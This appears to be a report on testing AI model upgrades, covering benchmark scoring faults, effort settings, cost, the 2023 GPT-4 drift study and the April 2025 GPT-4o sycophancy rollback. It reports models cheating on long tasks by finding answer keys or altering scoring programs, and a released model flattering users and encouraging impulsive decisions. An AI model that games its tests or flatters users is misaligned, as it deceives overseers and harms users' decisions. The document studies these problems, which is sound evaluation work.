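Reading individual cases helps separate real losses from artefacts. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15. The old model gave the correct total of $7,425. The new model gave $2,925, the total if only five classes are counted for the whole working week. This is a misreading of the problem, and a user could easily make a decision based on the wrong total.

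The answer key can also be wrong, even in well-known public benchmarks. Another of their examples asks for the loudest animal on Earth. The correct answer in the key is the blue whale, which the old model chose, while the new model wrongly chose the howler monkey. But if the question had been open-ended and the new model had answered "sperm whale", that would also have counted as a loss, even though the sperm whale's clicks are louder by most measures.

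Test software can also create false flips. If an answer reaches the length limit and stops before its conclusion, an automatic grader marks it wrong. Sheng and Lu left such answers out for this reason. A company that keeps its old length limit for a new model that reasons before answering could see many of these apparent losses, and could fix them by raising the limit. But if cost or speed prevents a higher limit, the cut-off answers are real failures of the assistant and belong in the count.

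## Measuring gains in reasoning and coding

Testers can count the answers gained and lost in an upgrade only if they have a rule for which answers are correct. Mathematics and programming have the clearest rules, and developers often claim their largest gains in these subjects, as Google did when it changed Bard's model. But a higher score can come from a better model, more computation, new tools or a fault in the test.

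### How the tests work

Reasoning tests use problems with a checkable answer. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to give the total. A script takes the last number from the model's answer and compares it with the correct answer, 72. It doesn't check the working, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound solution.

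For coding, the harness runs the program the model wrote. The first problem in OpenAI's HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems from 2021, is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and a limit and reports whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the limit. A faulty program might compare only neighbouring numbers. It would give the right answer for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0 with a limit of 0.3, because 3.9 and 4.0 are neighbours, but the wrong answer for 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 with a limit of 0.95, where the close pair is 5.9 and 5.0. If the tests had included no lists of the second kind, the faulty program would have passed.

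Harder coding tests give the model a whole software project and a bug report, then run the project's own tests on the repaired version. Code can pass those tests and still be so untidy that the project's maintainers would reject it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, therefore added FrontierCode 2.0 to its index in October. This private benchmark, made by Cognition, grades a change by whether a maintainer would merge it.

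Tests of longer work measure whether the model finishes a whole task. One task in Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent benchmark is to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, using the programme's expenditure reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes this task and reports OpenAI's result that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the benchmark's questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

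Scores depend heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly on each try has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in five tries, but only a 3 per cent chance of five successes. Counting any success suits a programmer who has a good set of tests to weed out the failures, while requiring all five suits an accountant who will ask once and use the answer.

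Benchmarks also differ in how they score partly finished work. OpenAI's headline figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, include partial credit. On the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, a submission has to meet every requirement, and a single invented citation reduces its score to zero.

### What size added to PaLM

*PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) compared versions of Google's model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. All three were trained on about the same amount of text, so the larger versions also used far more computation. With one attempt per problem, they solved 3.6, 15.9 and 26.2 per cent of HumanEval problems. The full-size LaMDA solved 14 per cent, slightly fewer than the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which has less than half as many parameters as LaMDA.

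More training could replace much of the extra size. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists a 62-billion-parameter PaLM that Google had trained for longer and that solved 23.7 per cent of HumanEval, close to the largest version's score.

On GSM8K, the paper's results separate the effects of size, reasoning and tools. The largest PaLM solved 17 per cent of the problems when it answered directly and 54 per cent when the prompt contained worked examples that led it to reason step by step. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 33 per cent with the same kind of prompt. Increasing the size added 21 points, while writing out the reasoning added 37 without changing the model's parameters. A calculator added another 4. These were research models answering carefully built prompts, so we can't tell from the scores how much Bard's users gained.

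Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers, Chowdhery and colleagues used the improvement from 8 to 62 billion parameters to predict how well their largest model would do. The model beat that prediction by more than 10 points on about a quarter of 150 tasks. Tasks that improved sharply included matching proverbs to stories and putting events in a logical order, while navigation puzzles improved little at any size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

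Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
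|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The second improvement per token is smaller than the first, but it raises the score by 44 points, compared with 25 for the first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

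This argument undermines the idea that a larger model suddenly acquires a new kind of skill. The jump still matters to users, since someone who needs a correct total gains nothing from four correct digits out of five. Both kinds of score are useful for an upgrade. Partial credit shows whether the old model was already close, and whole-task scoring shows how often users will get something they can use.

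### GPT-6.2 against GPT-6

OpenAI published four capability comparisons when it brought GPT-6.2 to ordinary chat in November 2026. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reported all four. The last column below shows the share of the gap between GPT-6's score and 100 per cent that GPT-6.2 closed.

| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 | GPT-6.2 | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
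|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 47.4% | 71.7% | 24.3 | 46% |
| Complex instructions | 62.5% | 78.1% | 15.6 | 42% |
| Expert tasks, lowest effort tested | 52% | 65% | 13 | 27% |
| Web research, highest effort | 54.4% | 64.5% | 10.1 | 22% |

The image score measures how well the model reads photographs, and OpenAI's examples of improvement were symbols on signs and text on labels. The second figure is the share of especially difficult prompts on which the model followed the instructions. The expert tasks are specialised professional work. The web figure comes from an internal version of BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. Because OpenAI used its own version, readers cannot compare the result with other companies' scores on the public one. None of the four specifically tests programming.

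Press reports of these figures give neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. If each test had 200 questions, even the smallest of the four gains would be slightly larger than chance usually produces. The bigger problem is probably that OpenAI chose the tests, wrote the questions and decided which results to announce. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبن إيه آي» تطلق «GPT-6.2» لتحسين فهم الصور وتنفيذ التعليمات المعقدة* cautions that the figures come from company tests and don't measure performance in all real-world conditions.

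Independent evidence is limited. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points at maximum effort, 2 more than GPT-6.1 Sol. But unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) notes that this score is for the API version, while ChatGPT's Chat tab runs a version tuned for conversation. Chat also moved to GPT-6.2 from GPT-6 Sol, not GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol scored 4 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol in September. Adding the 4-point and 2-point differences would not give the total gain, because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests between the two comparisons.

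The technology site TechRadar tried the chat version on six tasks with photographs. *GPT-6.2 사진 이해 점수 71.7%* (송, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 guessed where pictures had been taken about as well as GPT-6, but interpreted jokes and family photographs in more detail. Six tasks are too few to confirm or refute a gain of 24 points, but they suggest that the gain is uneven and that a user who mainly wants to identify places might not notice it.

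### Faults in the test

A coding test can reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports that OpenAI helped screen in 2024. In February 2026 the company audited 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In one case, the tests called a new function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. A correct fix that gave the function another name would have failed.

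The flawed problems make up at least 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent, so a model that didn't know what the tests expected would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. These problems can distort a comparison between the old and new models even though both face the same tests, because leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as OpenAI also found. A newer model that had seen the original repair could use the unexplained function name from memory, and would then score higher on the flawed problems even if it were no better at coding.

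OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, in 2026. Making a benchmark harder doesn't remove the fault, because longer tasks have more details that the tests can check but the description can leave out.

The harness can change a score by more than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. On its launch day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9 per cent on a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The foundation published both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and treats the first as the one to compare with other models.

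None of the 37-point difference comes from Astra's parameters. It may still be useful, since an operator could get much of the benefit by using the same memory features. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. To find out what an upgrade adds, an operator needs scores for the old and new models on the same harness, preferably the one its assistant will use.

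Cheating is harder to allow for. A model working on a long task may find the answer key or alter the scoring program instead of doing the work. For example, a model might succeed honestly in 50 of 100 runs, cheat in 20 and fail in 30. Its success rate is then 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 per cent if the runs with cheating are excluded.

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. An operator comparing a new model that cheats with an old one that seldom did should have someone read a sample of the successful runs, because the score alone can't show which runs involved cheating.

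A test also stops being useful when models solve nearly all of it. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 43 problems in a corrected edition. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

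A successor to Astra could be much better at mathematics yet show no gain on this set, or even score slightly lower because of a single mistake. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the science test GPQA Diamond from its index in September for the same reason, and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see.

### Separating the model from effort and tools

Companies often introduce a new model together with new settings. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it added a "max" setting, which gives the model more time to reason and check its work, and an "ultra" setting, which runs four agents in parallel by default (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*). Comparing GPT-5.6 on "ultra" with an older model on its ordinary setting would therefore mean comparing four agents with one.

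To separate the two effects, testers can run both models at both levels of effort. Suppose the scores come out like this:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 50% | 60% |
| **New model** | 58% | 72% |

Going from the old model at low effort to the new one at high effort gains 22 points. The new model scores 8 points higher than the old one at low effort and 12 points higher at high effort, so the gain from changing models depends on the effort setting. An operator should use the figure for the setting its users will have. If it could have raised the old model's effort at an acceptable price, it should credit the upgrade with only 12 of the 22 points.

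OpenAI's web research result partly meets this standard, because GPT-6.2 beat GPT-6 at all four effort levels. These are probably the levels subscribers can choose in Chat, which Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model* lists as Instant, Medium, High and Extra High. For the expert tasks, OpenAI announced figures only for the lowest effort level, which gives quick answers. Those figures don't show whether the 13-point gain remains when both models reason for longer.

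The same effort setting can also use different amounts of computation on different models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that the newer model produced roughly 10 to 30 per cent more output tokens than its predecessor across effort levels. Some of its 4-point gain may therefore have come from longer reasoning.

The software developer Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives a small example with costs. He asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and ran this prompt on the old and new Astra at three settings:

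| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37 cents | 11.55 cents |
| Xhigh | 33.85 cents | 17.70 cents |
| Max | 63.21 cents | 88.71 cents |

The new model's tokens cost 20 per cent less, so at maximum effort it must have written about 75 per cent more of them. At high effort it wrote about a fifth fewer. Each result comes from a single drawing, and another run might cost more or less. Even so, the results show why anyone claiming that a new model uses fewer tokens should give the effort setting. The safest way to compare the models is to plot each one's score against its cost at every setting, then compare scores at equal cost.

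Both models also need to be tested with the same tools. A gain in web research could come from a better search engine or from the new model writing better queries, and giving the old model the new search tool separates the two. Testers can also save search results and return the same pages to both models, but this works only while the models' queries are similar. If the new model runs a search that the old one never did, the saved collection will have no results for it, and the test will miss the skill it should measure.

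Comparisons between suppliers often have several of these problems at once. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK noted that Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over.

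The exclusion does not change which model scored higher. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* gives the scores as 78.3 per cent for Astra and 72.8 per cent for Fable. If each task counts equally, Fable would have scored 67.4 per cent by failing all nine missing tasks and 74.8 per cent with full marks on them, still below Astra's score.

### Cost and delay

Testers find the cost per successful task by dividing the cost of each attempt by the share of attempts that succeed. The legal benchmark is a good example because most attempts fail. The pass rates and costs below are OpenAI's, as Tabletowo lists them. The last column assumes that a lawyer spends $50 worth of time checking each attempt.

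| Model | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per pass | Cost per pass with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | $39.84 | $553 | $1,248 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15% | $6.35 | $42 | $376 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | $1.92 | $17 | $468 |

Sol costs less than half as much as Astra per successful piece of work if checking is free. Once a check costs more than about $11, Astra is cheaper because the lawyer has fewer bad drafts to read. In this calculation, every failure is due to chance, so another attempt could succeed. If a model can't do certain tasks at all, more attempts add cost without producing successful work.

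Costs per task are comparable only when the tasks are the same. In September, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra at $3.26 per task in its index. In November, after new tests had been added to the index, Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model as $6.24. Comparing GPT-6.1 Sol's September cost of $0.72 with GPT-6.2 Sol's November cost of $1.01 could therefore wrongly suggest that the upgrade made the same work 40 per cent more expensive.

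More computation usually means a longer wait too. If both Astra models wrote 100 tokens a second, the old one would have taken about two minutes to draw its pelican at maximum effort, and the new one nearly four. Running agents in parallel can shorten the wait but does not reduce the cost. Operators should record the typical delay and the delay for the slowest 5 per cent of answers, which an average hides. They can then set a time limit for each kind of request and count any later answer as a failure. With such limits, a strong model at high effort may score lower than a weaker one that answers immediately.

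### From benchmarks to ordinary chat

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had one of the largest benchmark gains of any ChatGPT upgrade but a muted reception. OpenAI reported that it scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, up from 38.8 per cent for GPT-5.1, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). Fox News' *ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 is here, and it feels rushed* compared the two models by hand and found that they behaved almost identically in most tests. The essay *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* recommended the model to people with very demanding work, but found it rather slow and a smaller improvement than its headline benchmarks implied.

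Both the benchmark and the reviewers could be right. Ordinary chat contains many requests that the old model already handled well, so a better model has little room to improve on them. Suppose one request in ten is as hard as the prompts in OpenAI's instruction test, and GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 do equally well on the rest. The gain of 15.6 points then becomes 1.56 points overall, or one extra success in every 64 requests. Someone who makes ten requests a day would benefit about once a week. A company whose staff send only hard requests would see the full gain.

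Hands-on reviews can easily miss real improvements. On ten hard prompts, a gain of 15.6 points amounts to one or two more successes, and Fox News observes that answers to the same prompt vary widely. Reviewers also tend to test only the new model and compare it with their memory of the old one. In TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*, the reviewer asked for five cheap dinners with overlapping conditions, then changed one of them. GPT-6.2 kept the rest of the plan intact. The reviewer recalled earlier models forgetting such conditions, but one success doesn't show how often GPT-6 would have failed on the same prompt.

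Benchmarks predict chat performance better when their tasks resemble what people ask. Artificial Analysis's index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, so a two-point gain on it is weak evidence that a model has become better at helping someone plan a holiday. OpenAI reports that on LifeVal, its test of difficult everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol beat the older GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost. LifeVal is closer to ordinary use, but it is again OpenAI's own test and consists of hard cases. An operator can get a better estimate by having people label a random sample of its users' requests as easy or hard, then weighting the gain on each group by how often such requests arrive.

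## Checking changes in manner and instruction-following

A model's score on a test depends on its capability (what it can do) and its behaviour (how it responds to the particular prompt). A model may be able to solve a problem but answer without working it out, or write a correct program but surround it with text that the customer's software can't read. Either looks like a loss of ability to the user, and a test that accepts only one form of answer will record it as one.

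An operator can fix a change in behaviour by rewording the prompt, changing a setting or cleaning up the output, but none of these will supply a capability that the new model lacks. To distinguish a change in behaviour from a lost capability, testers can repeat the failed questions with several prompts and answer formats. If any of these produces correct answers, the model still has the capability. If none does, the capability may be gone, or the testers may not have found the right prompt.

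Sometimes a chatbot's behaviour changes only because of a setting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two of its levels on 10 January 2026 because users preferred faster answers. It also shortened the "Extended" level by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. Until then, subscribers who asked for extended reasoning got less of it, and they could easily have concluded that the model had become worse.

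### The GPT-4 drift study

In July 2023 many people already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of their paper covered four tasks: recognising prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. They later added others, including an opinion survey and a medical exam. These are GPT-4's results on most of them:

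| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising primes (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Telling primes from composites (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, with step-by-step prompt | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Programs accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Survey questions on which it gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
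| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions answered by a Wikipedia search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The two rows on programs show how a change in behaviour can hide an improvement in capability. Chen and colleagues gave each model 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, asked for "the code only" and sent the reply straight to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's June snapshot usually enclosed its program in the quotation marks that a chat window uses to display code, and the judge rejected those replies. With the extra text removed, the June programs passed more often than the March ones, but a company whose software ran the replies directly would have seen most of them fail.

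The search agent had the opposite problem. Its software required each reply to be in a fixed format. In one example, the March snapshot found the right answer but didn't use that format, so the software returned an error. Some of the 37-point gain therefore probably came from better formatting, which a customer could have mistaken for better research.

The prime-number test attracted the most attention and the strongest criticism. The prompt asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters in March to about four in June, when it usually wrote just "No". Its accuracy fell, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent.

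Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. They ran the four snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 nearly always guessed "composite". Even the March snapshot's long answers listed the divisors to check and then gave a result without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at identifying primes and that only their guesses had changed.

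The revised paper therefore reports accuracy at telling primes from composites, which fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. If primes and composites were equally common, a model that labelled every number composite would score 50 per cent, close to the June figure. The March figure is harder to explain as guessing. If half the numbers were prime and GPT-4 still identified 97.6 per cent of those, it must have classified about 70 per cent of the composites correctly.

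The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about one in twenty composites between 1,000 and 20,000 has no factor that small. A test with ordinary composites would include many even numbers, which the March snapshot could probably recognise as composite. If so, it guessed on numbers without small factors, as Narayanan and Kapoor found, but "equally bad" is too strong a description of its performance on easier ones.

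The criticism does not undermine the finding that instruction-following changed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves reproduced the June snapshot's failure to reason step by step when told to. A test on identifying happy numbers also confirms the change. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March snapshot's accuracy from 27.0 to 83.6 per cent, but the June snapshot's only from 32.0 to 35.2. Without that instruction, the June snapshot did slightly better than the March one.

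Chen and colleagues also tested instructions that need almost no knowledge. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June, because the June snapshot capitalised the word inside the brackets. A person would hardly notice, but software that looks for an exact match would fail. Compliance with each of three formatting rules given alone changed by 4 points or less, but compliance with two of them together (removing quotation marks and adding a comma to each word) fell by 24 points.

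Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can break a product as thoroughly as a real loss of ability. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou, who co-wrote the study, as saying that it is very hard to say in general whether either model had improved or worsened.

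Their argument that capability had probably stayed the same applies to updates of one model. They reasoned that a developer does the expensive pre-training once and then changes behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. An operator moving to a new underlying model changes both the pre-training and the fine-tuning, so if a skill seems to be missing, the operator can't assume the new model has it and has to test for it with other prompts.

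### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI checked GPT-4o's manner before updating the model in April 2025, but still released a version that flattered its users. The company published two accounts within days of withdrawing it. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had meant the update to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective", but had relied too much on short-term feedback.

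The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data.

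Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. In some cases the memory feature made the sycophancy worse.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between paired answers and use of the product with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users.

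OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process. It released the model because the quantitative results were good, despite a few people's unease.

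A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and the trial also counted thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery during training, they will also reward it in the trial, and more users would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

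OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early test phase that users could opt into. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

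This was an update to an existing model, but the same thing can happen in an upgrade to a larger one, because the new model also goes through post-training with its own mixture of reward signals. An upgrade changes more of the training at once, so more combinations are untested. An operator therefore has to test the new model for flattery directly rather than rely on user ratings to reveal it.

A change in manner can also affect safety. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The company had intended the snapshot to improve the length of answers, but its monitoring software detected more flagged content.

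### Changes of tone in 2026

OpenAI now announces many changes in manner. The table draws on its release notes and its announcement *GPT‑5.1* (2025). The two entries marked with an asterisk draw on Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* and Gangwar's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (2026).

| Date | Model | Change in manner, according to OpenAI |
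|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less moralising |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
| 5 May* | GPT-5.5 Instant | More direct, fewer emoji and follow-up questions |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer long or bulleted answers |
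| June* | GPT-5.5 Instant | "More fun to talk to" |

Five of these eight changes came without a new model name, and OpenAI describes the January one as an update to the system prompt. The changes don't all go in the same direction. OpenAI's October note on GPT-6 in Chat covers its layout and timing but not its tone, so finding out whether the tone changed requires measuring it.

An official acknowledgement shows that the developer intended a change, which is better evidence than a user's impression, but it doesn't show how large the change was. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives figures only for factual errors, reporting 26.8 per cent fewer with web access and 19.7 per cent fewer without, on questions in fields such as medicine and law. It illustrates tone with a few pairs of answers that the company chose.

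In one pair, the user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 begins with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", which OpenAI calls unhelpful. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.3 goes straight into the answer, but that answer's first sentence also reassures the user that there is usually nothing wrong with people in this position, and a later heading reads "You might not be the problem". The GPT-5.3 answer has nine numbered sections, compared with six in the GPT-5.2 answer. Near the end it offers "a sharper take" with the words "If you want", the kind of phrase that OpenAI set out to reduce two weeks later. The opening is less effusive, but the example is weak evidence that GPT-5.3 reassures users less overall.

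Users' impressions are even weaker evidence, though they can suggest what to test. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one common explanation for the complaints of 2023, which is that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it. A chatbot could therefore seem to get worse even if the model never changed. If several customers complain that a new model lectures them, the operator should count lectures in saved answers from both models before accepting the complaint.

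Researchers have measured some changes independently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The review also notes that none of the drift studies it covers states how small a change its method could detect. Chen and colleagues came closest by running the same GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Between the March and June snapshots, 27 per cent of the model's answers to an opinion survey changed, compared with only 2.8 per cent between the two March runs and 7.0 per cent between the two June runs.

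How testers access the model also affects the results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares flattery in the API and the chat interface and, as its title indicates, finds a difference. An operator should therefore test the complete assistant, with its own system prompt and memory, even if the API is easier to automate.

### Whether larger or newer models flatter more

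Early research suggested that moving to a larger model would make flattery worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises a study in which larger language models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. More recent results conflict.

In several tests of models that handle images or video, the larger models were less sycophantic. In *Flattery in Motion* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL's sycophancy score was 44.9 with 7 billion parameters, 18.9 with 32 billion and 15.3 with 72 billion. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy among small open models, though its statistics imply a sample of only six. However, *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that total sycophancy rose with size in most of the models it covered.

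Tests on text are no clearer. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models personas to play and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model (70 billion parameters) was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely. Both papers suggest that training methods, as well as size, probably matter.

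These studies also measure different kinds of flattery, and a larger model could show less of one and more of the other. Accepting a user's false description of a picture is partly a failure to see what is in it, so better vision helps. Repeating a user's political opinion requires the model to work out what that opinion is, and a more capable model may be better at that too.

Newer models don't seem to flatter users much less than older ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots models' sycophancy against their release dates and finds a small upward trend since 2024 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Every model gave users more considerations in favour of their view than against it. An operator can't use a new model's size or release date to predict how much it will flatter users, so the operator has to test it.

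### What to count

The earlier comparison method still applies. Both models receive the same inputs, and the old model runs twice to show how much its manner varies by chance. For each kind of behaviour, the table lists a measure and a shortcut that would miss part of the change.

| Behaviour | What to count | Shortcut to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Median words and the longest 5 per cent, for each kind of request | One average for all requests |
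| Format | Answers that the software can read; answers with lists, headings or emoji | Reading answers only in a chat window |
| Tone | Answers with reassurance, apologies, lectures or closing offers | Looking only for the old model's habits |
| Flattery | How often an answer moves towards the user's stated view | Counting compliments |
| Stated uncertainty | Errors among answers given without a caveat | Counting caveats |
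| Obedience to the system prompt | Conversations in which every instruction holds | Testing one instruction at a time |

A script can count length, format and some features of tone. It can find "If you want" at the end of an answer, but someone first has to notice that the new model uses it. Testers should read perhaps 100 of the new model's answers before listing the phrases to search for, because a list based on the old model's habits will make the new one look better.

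To measure flattery, testers can ask the same question twice with opposite opinions attached. For example, one user writes that she thinks her brother should repay a loan and another that he shouldn't, with all other facts the same. If the assistant supports both, it has agreed with at least one of them instead of advising her. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes a test of this kind. According to *PARROT* (2025), ELEPHANT also measures excessive validation, indirect answers and acceptance of the user's framing, over 10,404 queries. OpenAI updated its published rules for model behaviour in August 2026 to clarify how an assistant should handle false premises, so testers should use the current rules when they assess how it responds to a user's framing.

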